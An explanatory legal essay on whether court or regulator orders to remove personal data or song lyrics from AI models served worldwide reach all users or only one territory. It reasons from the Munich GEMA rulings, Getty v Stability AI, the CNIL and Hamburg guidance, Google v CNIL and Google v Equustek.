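# Territorial reach of court-ordered data removal from AI models served worldwide

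## What does it mean to order information removed from a model used worldwide?

A removal order is a binding decision by a court or regulator that requires a company to erase information, block it or stop producing it. Such orders have long applied to newspaper archives, search results and social media posts, and they now also concern large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company usually serves the same model in most of the world's countries, but the authority behind the order governs only one country or region. The order might therefore mean global removal, which takes effect for every user, or regional removal, which takes effect only for users in that authority's territory. No court is known to have settled which of the two a person can demand when the information comes from the model itself, so lawyers have to reason by analogy from older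 disputes, mostly about search engines and social media.

Suppose a man in Lyon has a spent conviction for fraud, meaning one old enough that the law no longer holds it against him for most purposes. A US company's chatbot mentions the conviction to anyone who asks about him by name. He sues in France, and a French court orders the company to remove the conviction from its model. The company serves the model in 150 countries and also publishes a version that anyone may download and run. The order does not specify where it applies.

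### One model, many copies

To train a language model, a developer runs a huge amount of text through it and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The weights stay fixed after training and determine how the model responds to any prompt in any language. Court reports from Lyon and cookbooks from Ohio shape the same weights. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from France's data protection authority, describes the contribution of each piece of training data as diffuse and the methods for tracing it as still under research.

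The developer then copies the finished weights to data centres. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lists GPT-5.4 (version dated 5 March 2026) at many sites, including ones in Brazil, France, Japan and South Africa. If customers choose the "global" option, any site with the model may process their requests, so a machine in Brazil may answer a question from Lyon. Other companies work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, it may by default route commercial customers' traffic to the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting that keeps a request on US machines, but the default is "global".

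The developer does not always run the machines that serve its model. Google Cloud, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its own regional, multi-region and worldwide connections. These arrangements do not create a French edition of the model, and as far as the version labels show, users in Lyon and Osaka get answers from identical weights.

### Where the company could withhold the conviction

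The company could start by searching its training data for the man's name and deleting the reports of his trial. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that a training dataset is like a database in that items can be found and removed. But the deletion doesn't change a model that has already trained on the text, and helps only with the next one. For this reason, the CNIL recommends that companies tell people whether they have interpreted an erasure request as applying to the training data or the model.

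A model's weights don't store information as separate entries that can be deleted. The most dependable way to remove information is to take it out of the dataset and train a new model from scratch, but this is expensive. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites a figure of 184,000 GPU hours for the original training of a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Cheaper methods, called unlearning, alter the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned the information. How well they work, and in which languages, is a separate question.

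Even retraining a model from scratch does not guarantee what it will produce. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who removes one person's records and retrains. The new model has still learned from the records of similar people, so a user who types in the person's address and demographic details may get an answer that reveals that person's health. Similarly, in the Lyon case, a user who supplies a few details of the old trial might get the right guess from a model that was never trained on the reports.

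The third possibility is an output filter, a check outside the weights that stops all or part of an answer from reaching the user. Hutson and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a filter that recognises one person's name or other personal facts and leaves them out. They note that a company can push a new filter, or a new standing instruction to the model, to every copy within minutes. But the weights still hold whatever they held before, and reworded questions can get past a filter. A crude filter will also block answers about other people with the same name.

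The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, provided the company shows that the filters are robust. It prefers general rules that keep personal data out of answers, rather than a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist changes the pattern of the model's answers, which may let an outsider work out who is on it.

Finally, the conviction may come from outside the model. Many assistants search the web or a connected document store before they answer, and the CNIL warns that people may wrongly believe a model contains data about them when another part of the system supplied it. If the chatbot retrieved the man's conviction from a newspaper archive, retraining the model would be very expensive and would not change the answer. He would need a change to the search component or its sources. The newspaper could take the article down, or a search engine could delist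 it, which means removing the link from results, usually for searches on his name, while the page stays online. According to the CNIL, a supplier that builds a document store into its system must deal with requests about it, but if a third party added the store, the request goes to the third party.

### What kind of order

"Remove" could therefore mean several quite different things, and the legal basis of the order narrows them down.

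One basis for a removal order is data protection law. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person may in certain cases require an organisation that controls their data to erase it. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, set out two further duties. An organisation that has passed the data to others must notify them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. One that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to inform other organisations that control it. Such an order targets the data as well as what users see, so it raises the question of whether a model's weights contain personal data, which lawyers dispute.

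The right has limits. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that correctly describes public officials' functions. Retraining would be very expensive, and the company may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the company must in principle find a solution. The Lyon man's case resembles both. He is a private person and the information could seriously harm him, but it is accurate, and the general-purpose model containing it would be very expensive to retrain.

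An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It can rest on many kinds of claim, including defamation, privacy and copyright. If the French court ordered the company to stop telling users about the conviction, a working filter would be enough, whatever remained in the weights. But where legislation requires the removal of training data, Bogen and colleagues think that suppressing outputs alone would probably not be enough.

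The most drastic order is to destroy the model. Hutson and colleagues describe two American examples. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built on users' images, and the case against Kurbo led to an order to delete models trained on children's data. Destroying a model avoids the need to find a particular person's data in the weights, but it looks wildly excessive as a way to remove one conviction from a general-purpose model. Hutson and colleagues also report legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend's argument that inflexible use of this remedy can be grossly disproportionate.

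The choice between these orders partly determines their territorial reach. An injunction about answers can easily apply to some users and not to others. An order to destroy the model has no obvious regional form, because the company would have to keep the weights to go on serving the model outside France. It is harder to say whether an order to erase data from the weights can be limited to one region. The company could run two models, serving altered weights in France and the old ones everywhere else. But it would then still have the old weights, and it is not clear that a court would call that erasure.

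### Four legal questions

Behind the phrase "can a French court do that?" lie four questions, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

1. **May this court hear the case?** This is the question of jurisdiction. The man lives in Lyon and people there read the chatbot's answers about him, but the defendant is American. The court needs a sufficient connection to the dispute or to the company.
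2. **Whose law applies?** A court that may hear a case does not always decide it under its own country's law. This matters here because some countries allow people to repeat a true conviction however old it is.
3. **Where must the defendant comply?** This is the scope of the remedy. The court may have every right to hear the case, apply French law, and still confine its order to users in France.
4. **Will another country enforce the order?** If the company refuses, the man may need help from an American court. He may not need it if the company has enough money or business in France for the French court to apply pressure itself.

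The dispute over global versus regional removal is mainly about the scope of the remedy, but the practical effect of a broad order depends on enforcement. A court could order removal in all 150 countries and find that no foreign court will enforce the order.

### What counts as "in France"?

A court that limits its order to France could define that limit in at least four ways: by the user's location, the residence of the person the information is about, the server's location, or the language of the query. The table shows whether an order limited to France would cover each of four imaginary queries about the Lyon man.

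| Query | By user's location | By the man's residence | By server location | By language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour in Lyon asks in French; a server in Sweden answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A recruiter in Montreal asks in French; a server in Virginia answers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A landlord in Paris asks in English; a server in France answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A journalist in Chicago asks in English; a server in France answers | No | Yes | Yes | No |

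No two columns agree.

The familiar approach is geoblocking, which withholds content based on the user's location. Companies usually infer that location from the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Geoblocking hides the information from the man's neighbours but not from the recruiter in Montreal, who may matter more to him if he is looking for work in Canada.

Unlike the rest, residence determines whose information the order protects but not who may read it. Used alone, it amounts to global removal for as long as he lives in France. If he moved to Brussels, the order would need a rule on whether it still protected him.

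Server location is probably the worst of the four. Companies move requests between data centres for reasons unrelated to the people involved. Microsoft's EU option keeps processing inside the Union but allows any member state, so a query from Lyon may well run in Sweden. Even customers who ask for a single region may not get France. For GPT-5.1, the only European entry on Microsoft's list of pay-per-token regional sites is in Sweden. An order that covered only servers in France might miss most of the French public.

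Language is also a poor guide to a user's country. French is spoken in Quebec, Belgium, Switzerland and much of West Africa, and a user in Lyon can type a question in English.

Some of these options are unavailable for the downloadable version. When people run the weights on their own computers, the company cannot see their location or queries and has no server on which to put a filter. Only changes made to the weights would carry over to the file. A change that stopped the model from stating the man's conviction would apply to every user of the new file, in France or elsewhere. Limiting the change to French would require a model that could not state the conviction in French but could in other languages. Copies already downloaded would not change. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model, citing Llama, Meta's family of downloadable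 models, which has passed one billion downloads.

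## Does the law treat the information as being in the weights?

Server location is a poor way to limit an order, but it may help decide whether a company is breaking the law at all. If the weights contain the Lyon man's conviction, a company that keeps them in a French data centre may be breaking the law there before anyone asks the chatbot a question. Otherwise, only the chatbot's answers can be unlawful, and those reach users in identifiable places.

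The question under data protection law is whether the weights contain personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In copyright cases, courts consider whether the weights contain a copy of a protected work. The man can rely only on data protection law, because copyright protects the wording of a newspaper's report on his trial but not the fact that a court convicted him, and the right to object to copying belongs to the newspaper. A copyright ruling that a model's weights contain song lyrics therefore does not decide his case.

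### Personal data

HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, most clearly rejects treating the information as being in the weights. Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, and turns each into a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then captures how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make *Mühe*, German for effort). According to the paper, the model does not store the name itself.

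In its legal argument, HmbBfDI compares these fragments with things the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. HmbBfDI argues that tokens do not, and that the learned relations between them reflect patterns of language rather than information about Mia Müller. It concludes that storing a model is not processing of personal data, and that people cannot demand erasure from the model itself but can still demand it for a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority, which the paper cites, took a similar view and compared a model to a statistical report compiled from personal data.

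The argument from tokens is weak, because a page can contain personal data even though no single letter on it is about anybody. What matters is whether the parts together let someone recover information about a person. One of HmbBfDI's replies is that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key restores the training data in full, but the man in Lyon is worried about only one sentence.

The more serious reply relies on EU case law, under which information counts as personal only if someone could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI believed that models typically reproduce training text only under targeted attacks. These attacks require expertise and access to the original training data to confirm the result, and they may be illegal in Germany.

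The law firm VISCHER (2024) applied the same test but reached a different conclusion. In its view, the prompt is the means of identification, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt depends on the application. Someone seems likely to use it when the application is a public chatbot and the prompt is the name of a man whom landlords and recruiters look up. German authorities did not all adopt Hamburg's view either. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Württemberg's authority expects providers to assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output. The federal authority, BfDI (2025), stated that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

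The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, requires them to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used.

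The CNIL follows that opinion and considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. People's rights then cover the model as well as the training data. The man may first have to show that the model has retained something about him. A developer that cannot find his information in the weights may ask him for prompts that bring it out. The CNIL recommends that developers also have their own procedure for querying the model. If the developer finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation (the model retaining training material closely enough to reproduce it), it should tell him so.

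The next step depends on the harm to him and the cost to the company. The CNIL allows a company to collect requests and deal with them together in a periodic retraining, rather than produce a new model after each one. Since the GDPR normally gives the company one month to respond, or three in complex cases, it may need a filter in the meantime. After retraining, it should supply the new version to its users, if necessary oblige them by contract to use it, and encourage anyone with an older version to delete or replace it. The CNIL also warns that better unlearning methods could oblige companies to grant requests they can refuse today.

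In practice, the man could end up with an output filter under either the Hamburg or the French view. He would have no further claim concerning the model under the Hamburg view, whereas the filter would only be a substitute for retraining under the French one.

### Copies of protected works

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies, one Irish and one American. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that both sides agreed the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words, chorus or first verse of a named song were. The chatbot answered without searching the web,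 and its answers contained recognisable but altered versions of the lyrics.

OpenAI replied that GEMA had provoked these answers, partly by setting up custom chatbots as "experts" on lyrics. To show what a determined user can do, OpenAI wrote a prompt with thirteen riddles whose answers spelled out lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's lawyers had used simpler prompts. It also found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance.

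The court then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are legally a copy. EU copyright law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". OpenAI argued that no identifiable part of a model embodies a song, whereas with every earlier technology one could identify the data that embodied a work, even if the data lay in fragments. The court did not require anyone to identify such a part. It was enough that training had enabled the model to generate text that recognisably reproduced the lyrics. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.

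OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception covers the preparation of training data but found that it does not cover the copies that end up in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

GEMA got the lyrics out with ordinary questions, which also counts against the Hamburg paper's assumption that training text can be extracted from a model only by attacking it. But the court cited research that links memorisation to how often a text appears in the training data. The words of a hit song appear on a great many websites, while an old conviction may appear in two local news reports. GEMA's method of proof would not help the man much either, because a model would hardly reproduce three verses by accident but could guess or invent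 a statement as short as "he was convicted of fraud".

The court issued two bans. The first prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in language models, as it had done in models 4 and 4o. The second prohibits it from reproducing them or making them available in the chatbot's answers. OpenAI can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. The court also ordered OpenAI to disclose how far it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and held it liable for damages. A filter might satisfy the second ban but would not satisfy the first. OpenAI had told the court that unlearning a particular text was not possible in the current state of research, and that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany.

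The ruling is not final. An appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court and was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). No appeal judgment is known.

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from text prompts. According to Conventus Law, GEMA had entered lyrics, a style and a title, and the model had produced matching melodies for six well-known compositions. Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data, but the court considered this irrelevant because GEMA's claim concerned only six works. The court also no longer required the model to have taken over a whole work, only some of the content itself.

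This evidence was thinner than in the OpenAI case. GEMA had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The court held that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, since the prompt and the weights stay the same. That is a fair point about what the weights contain, but few users will encounter a melody that surfaces once in 176 attempts. Suno can also appeal.

A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, objected to the use of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). That left a claim of secondary infringement. UK law restricts the import and distribution of "infringing copies", and Getty argued that the model's weights were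 such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed, writing that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Adde (2026) likewise reports a finding that the weights never contained or stored infringing copies of the photographs.

The two courts heard different arguments, however. Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. It argued that weights could be an infringing copy without storing any. GEMA had outputs to show that the lyrics were in the model. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* also warns against treating the decisions as simple opposites. An English court with good evidence of memorised works might well agree with the Munich court.

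In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on whether an "infringing copy" must contain an actual copy. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that if Getty wins, a model trained abroad on copyright works without permission could count as an infringing copy in the UK. There is no known Court of Appeal ruling.

The Court of Justice could settle the question for the EU in *Like Company v Google*, but it may well not. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google used its news articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced the articles in answers. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training. Meese reports that when the Munich court decided not to refer GEMA's case, it pointed to *Like Company* as the case that would clarify the law.

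On 3 November 2026 the Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it not answer either training question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He also did not think that training was an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He still discussed training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He takes the view that it involves acts of reproduction, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar would usually allow such copying under the text and data mining exception if the developer had lawful access to the works.

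An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow this opinion, their judgment will deal with articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web and leave open whether trained weights contain copies.

### What follows for territory

Copyright is a set of national rights, even within the EU, where directives have made those rights similar. A finding that the weights contain a copy therefore raises the question of which country that copy is in.

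The order against OpenAI does not specify a territory. But according to LG München I, GEMA sought protection for Germany, so the court applied German law, and OpenAI provided the models on servers around the European Economic Area, including at one site in Germany. The most natural reading is that the first ban covers copies in Germany. OpenAI seems to have expected this, since it warned that it would have to close its German service, not its worldwide one.

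The Suno order, LG München I (2026), more explicitly ties its bans on copying to particular territories. One covers copying for training in the United States. Another, as Conventus Law reports, covers memorised copies in Germany, where the model was stored on servers. The court judged the training under US law and left open whether weights are copies under that law.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, a country's copyright law may apply wherever a data centre holds the weights. A model hosted in Brazil, France, Japan and South Africa could face claims under four different laws. The result would be separate national orders rather than one global order, and a company might escape some of them by moving its servers. If OpenAI moved the weights from Germany to Virginia, it would arguably comply with the ban on copies in the model without removing any lyrics from the weights. The ban on outputs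 would still apply to answers in Germany.

Taylor Wessing (2026) finds the same gap in Getty's case. Stability's weights entered the UK only in the downloadable version of the model, while the web version ran on servers abroad. Even if Getty won its appeal, the web version would presumably not infringe.

But OpenAI might instead find a way to take the lyrics out of the weights and copy the new weights to all its data centres. The lyrics would then disappear for users everywhere, even though the court had ruled only on Germany. So the reach of an order about weights may depend more on how the company chooses to comply than on the order's wording.

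Courts might also come to care less about where servers are. According to an IE-Forum account of the March 2026 hearing in *Like Company*, Szpunar suggested that the Court might have to look at the whole series of acts that led to an infringement to decide where the damage occurred. He cited *Acacia*, an earlier case on design rights. Google's lawyer objected that copyright consists of separate rights. If the Court adopted Szpunar's suggestion, moving the weights abroad would probably protect a company less.

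The GDPR, by contrast, does not depend on where the servers are. Under Article 3, it applies to processing in the context of a company's EU establishment, even if the processing takes place outside the Union. It can also apply to companies without an EU establishment if they offer services to people there. If the CNIL is right that models contain personal data, the GDPR may cover the Lyon man's data in Virginia as well as in Paris, in which case moving the weights would not avoid it.

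If Hamburg is right that the weights contain no personal data, the dispute concerns only the chatbot's output, which the company could filter for users in France. That makes regional removal easier to carry out, but it does not establish that the man has to accept it. The company is still processing his data when the chatbot tells a recruiter in Montreal about his conviction.

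## How far have courts made search engines delist results?

Courts in Europe and Canada have had to decide whether a search engine must hide results about a person from users, such as the recruiter in Montreal, who live outside the country whose law protects that person. These decisions apply to a model's weights only by analogy.

### The right to delisting

The leading European ruling is *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union built on its May 2014 judgment in *Google Spain*. Under *Google Spain*, a person can require a search engine to delist pages about them from searches on their name, even if the pages are lawful and the results cause no harm. The person's rights normally outweigh the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the pages through that search, but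 they may not if the person has a role in public life.

Google had this duty even though its headquarters were in America. A local subsidiary sold the advertising that made the search engine profitable, and that was enough to bring the searches under EU law. The right now rests on Article 17 of the GDPR, which the Lyon man would also use against an AI company.

*Google Spain* left open which versions of the search engine had to remove the links. Google removed them only from versions with European addresses, such as google.fr. On 21 May 2015 the CNIL gave Google formal notice to remove links from every version whenever Google granted a request, and Google refused. After the deadline, Google offered to also hide the links, on every version, from anyone whose IP address suggested they were in the requester's country of residence. The CNIL thought this insufficient and fined Google €100,000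 on 10 March 2016.

Google asked France's highest administrative court to annul the fine. It argued that the CNIL had disregarded the international-law principles of courtesy and non-interference between states, and had disproportionately restricted free expression. The French court noted that people in France could open any national version of Google, and that all versions used the same databases and index. It therefore treated the search engine as a single act of data processing, subject to French law. It was less sure what this meant for delisting, so in July 2017 it referred that question to the Court of Justice.

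### Why EU law did not require worldwide delisting

The judges could require Google to delist results only on the version of its search engine for the country where the person made the request, on the versions for all EU member states, or on every version in the world.

The Court of Justice accepted much of the CNIL's case. It agreed that worldwide delisting would fully achieve the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection, and that a search outside the EU can have immediate and substantial effects on a person whose life is centred inside it. The Lyon man, for example, could lose a job because of what the recruiter reads in Canada. For these reasons, the Court said, the EU's legislature would be entitled to require worldwide delisting.

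But the judges found that the legislature had not extended the right to delisting beyond the EU. Many other countries have no such right or approach it differently, and the balance between privacy and freedom of information varies greatly around the world. The GDPR sets that balance for the EU through an exception to the right to erasure, but its wording does not set it for other countries. It also gives national data protection authorities procedures for reaching joint decisions within the EU, but none for delisting outside it. *Territorial scope of the "right to erasure" limited to the EU* (Rucz, 2019) presents this lack of procedures as one of the grounds for concluding that the legislature had not meant the right to extend further.

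The ruling interprets a statute, so a new EU law could change the answer. The judges wrote that there was "currently" no obligation to delist results worldwide, and they did not find that doing so would be wrong in principle.

The judges also rejected limiting delisting to a single member state. The EU had replaced its data protection directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so that people would have consistent protection throughout the Union. Delisting should therefore in principle cover all member states. The public's interest in a page may still differ from one member state to another, partly because each country writes its own exemptions for journalism. The national authorities concerned must resolve such differences together and reach a single decision that binds them all. In exceptional circumstances one authority can act alone, but only on its own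 territory and for no more than three months.

If a court applied the same rule to a chatbot, the provider would normally have to remove the data for users throughout the EU, so a filter that worked only in France would not be enough.

### How delisting by location works, and how it leaks

Within the EU, a search engine must take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people from reaching the links through a search on the person's name. While the case was under way, Google began choosing which version of its results to show by the user's estimated location instead of the web address they typed.

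Under this arrangement, Google can keep a page in its index and decide for each search whether to show it. When someone searches for the man's name, Google estimates which country they are in and omits the link if that country is in the EU. The table compares this arrangement with the earlier proposals.

| Search on the man's name | Google's practice in 2015 | With Google's later offer | EU-wide, by location | Worldwide, as the CNIL demanded |
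|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Lyon, on google.fr | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| From Lyon, on google.com | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| From Berlin, on google.com | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| From Montreal, on google.ca | Visible | Visible | Visible | Hidden |

Anyone in Lyon can get around location-based delisting with a VPN, a service that routes an internet connection through another place. If the connection appears to come from Canada, Google will show Canadian results. A mistake about the user's location would have the same effect. 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, reads the phrase "seriously discourage" as an acknowledgement that geoblocking deters people even though a VPN can defeat it.

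Even where delisting applies, it affects only searches on the person's name, so a neighbour in Lyon could still find the report by searching for the victim of the fraud or using the newspaper's own archive.

Under the legal standard, delisting can be adequate even if some users in the EU get around it. The judges did not say how many, and left the French court to decide whether Google's measures were good enough. Those users are probably a smaller worry for the Lyon man than the recruiter in Canada, who can see the results without a VPN because EU-wide delisting doesn't apply there.

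### France and Italy

The Court of Justice added that EU law does not prohibit worldwide delisting either. A national court or data protection authority may weigh the person's privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards of fundamental rights and, where appropriate, order delisting on all versions of the search engine. 5RB warned that member states could take contrasting approaches as a result, and France and Italy did.

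France's Conseil d'État (2020) annulled Google's fine on 27 March 2020. The CNIL had fined Google on the basis that only worldwide delisting could satisfy EU law, which was now clearly mistaken. The CNIL defended the fine by citing the power that the Court of Justice had left to national authorities, but the Conseil d'État replied that no French legislation allowed delisting beyond the EU. In any case, the CNIL had not done the required weighing, as the wording of its own decision made clear (Blocman, 2020, *Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing to all its geographical extensions*).

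O'Petit, a member of the French parliament, asked in the written question *Portée territoriale du droit à l'oubli sur Internet* whether the government would legislate to make worldwide delisting automatic. The justice ministry answered in July 2020 that only parliament could extend delisting beyond Europe, and that parliament had so far shown no wish to do so. Even with such a law, the CNIL would have to compare, in each case, the harm to the person with and without worldwide delisting. The ministry also feared forum shopping, in which people all over Europe might send their requests to the CNIL because French law offered worldwide delisting and was therefore more favourable to them.

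The Italian case concerned a man who had been involved in a criminal case that was dismissed. Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Court of Cassation opens the door to global delisting/removal orders* reports that outdated news about the criminal case was still online and that he had professional interests outside Europe. The search engine had already removed the links from its EU versions. In October 2017 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to remove them from its non-EU versions too. A court in Milan limited the order to the EU in 2020, and the Garante appealed.

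In November 2022 Italy's Court of Cassation, which reviews how lower courts interpret the law, sided with the Garante on the main point. As translated in *The Italian Court of Cassation allows global delisting/removal orders against search engines* (Apa and Foco, 2023), the principle laid down in order 34658/2022 allows Italian authorities to require delisting on all versions of a search engine, including non-European ones, if they first weigh the person's privacy against freedom of information by Italian standards. The Conseil d'État had looked for a statute and found none, but the Italian judges relied on the constitution. *Sul diritto all’oblio e obblighi di deindicizzazione globale* (Peron, 2023) reproduces the official principle, which ties the right to be forgotten to the constitutional protection of personal dignity.

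The Italian court recognised that worldwide orders might conflict with other countries' laws, according to Global Data Review's *Google loses another global right to be forgotten appeal* (2022). But it left Italian authorities to weigh the competing interests and told them to use Italian standards. This does not seem to address the Court of Justice's point that other countries may balance these interests differently.

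The Lyon man could borrow part of the Italian complainant's argument. If he is applying for jobs in Canada, he has a concrete reason why removal in the EU does not protect him. But his claim is weaker in other ways. A French court had convicted him, whereas the Italian had been cleared. He is also suing in France, where the Conseil d'État has held that the CNIL cannot order worldwide delisting without new legislation. The civil court hearing his case belongs to a separate branch of the French judiciary, but it would presumably also want to know what law lets it order worldwide removal.

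### Google v Equustek

Canada's highest court had upheld a worldwide order two years before the European judgment, in a case about trade secrets and unlawful sales. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling an Equustek product and passing it off as Datalink's own, and of using Equustek's confidential information to build a competing device, the GW1000. Datalink ignored a series of court orders, left the province and kept selling through its websites from an unknown location. Equustek could not get the hosting companies to take the sites down, so in September 2012 it asked Google to remove them from its search results.

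Google at first refused, then agreed to remove specific pages if Equustek obtained an order against Datalink. In December 2012 a judge ordered Datalink to stop doing business through any website, and over the next few weeks Google delisted 345 pages, but only on google.ca. Datalink moved its material to new pages on the same sites. A customer in Vancouver could still find the sites by using another country's version of Google. Most people who bought the GW1000 lived outside Canada, so they were not using google.ca. Delisting by user location would have hidden the results from the customer in Vancouver but not from buyers abroad.

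In June 2014 Justice Fenlon ordered Google to stop showing any part of the websites in its search results anywhere in the world until the trial was over. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), upheld the order by seven votes to two.

The majority started from the principle that a court with authority over a company can control what that company does anywhere in the world, if necessary to make an injunction effective. Canadian courts had already granted worldwide orders to freeze a defendant's assets. Fenlon had drawn a comparison with a warehouse, which a court could order to stop shipping a defendant's goods even if some of the customers lived abroad.

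To decide whether to use that power, the court applied a three-part test for temporary injunctions: there must be a serious issue to try, the applicant must face harm that a later judgment could not repair, and the balance of convenience must favour an order. Google did not dispute that the first two conditions were met. As for convenience, Google would have to act only at the place from which it controlled its search engine, and it acknowledged that it could change results fairly easily, as it already did for child sexual abuse material and copyright complaints. Since most of the sales took place outside Canada, the majority concluded that only a worldwide order could realistically prevent the harm.

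Google also relied on comity, the restraint and respect that one country's courts show towards another's laws and decisions. It argued that a foreign court might not have granted such an order and that obeying it might break foreign law. The majority called this theoretical. Google had conceded that most countries would probably recognise intellectual property rights and treat the sale of pirated goods as unlawful, and it had produced no evidence of an actual conflict. If it found one, it could ask the courts of British Columbia to change the order. The majority thought it unfair to make Equustek prove, country by country, that the order was permissible. Google soon sought protection from an American court, which matters for enforcement.

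Justices Côté and Rowe agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should have declined to. They considered the order permanent in effect, because Equustek now had little reason to go to trial and had not asked for a default judgment in about five years. In their view, Google was not a party to the dispute and had not helped Datalink break the earlier order. Datalink breached that order as soon as it launched a website, whether or not anyone could find the site on Google. They thought Equustek could instead have gone to the courts in France, where Datalink had assets.

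They also doubted that the order worked, because people could still reach the sites through other search engines, links, email and social media. This objection seems overstated, since Google handled 70 to 75 per cent of searches worldwide and nobody disputed that Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in Google's results. Their point about supervision is stronger, because Datalink kept launching new sites and by March 2016 the court had amended the order at least seven times to add them.

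The Canadian and European judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The European court had to decide what a statute required of every search engine after every successful request. The Canadian court was using its discretion in one dispute, after earlier orders had been defied, to protect a kind of right that most countries recognise. An AI company's lawyers can distinguish *Equustek* on these grounds when the claim is about a person's past.

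### Does a model resemble a search index?

These cases are relevant to AI models even though Google had different versions for different countries and a model has one set of weights. Google's versions shared an index, and the list of results that Google built from it for each search varied by country. In a chatbot, the weights correspond roughly to the index and the answer to the list of results. An output filter that checks the user's location is the counterpart of delisting by location, and the European judgment points towards a filter for all users in the EU.

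The Court of Justice limited the duty to delist to the EU, even though it accepted that Google's search engine carried out a single act of processing and relied on this in bringing it under EU law. The CNIL had insisted that delisting must apply to the whole of that processing. The ruling also undermines the similar argument that a company must remove information from its AI model worldwide because there is only one model. The Lyon man would need a further reason for the court to treat a chatbot differently.

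The comparison with delisting works less well if the court orders the company to remove the conviction from the model's weights. Delisting removes a page from the results of searches for a person's name, but the page stays online and other searches can still find it. Removing the conviction from the weights could affect answers to questions that never mention the man, such as a historian's question about fraud trials in Lyon.

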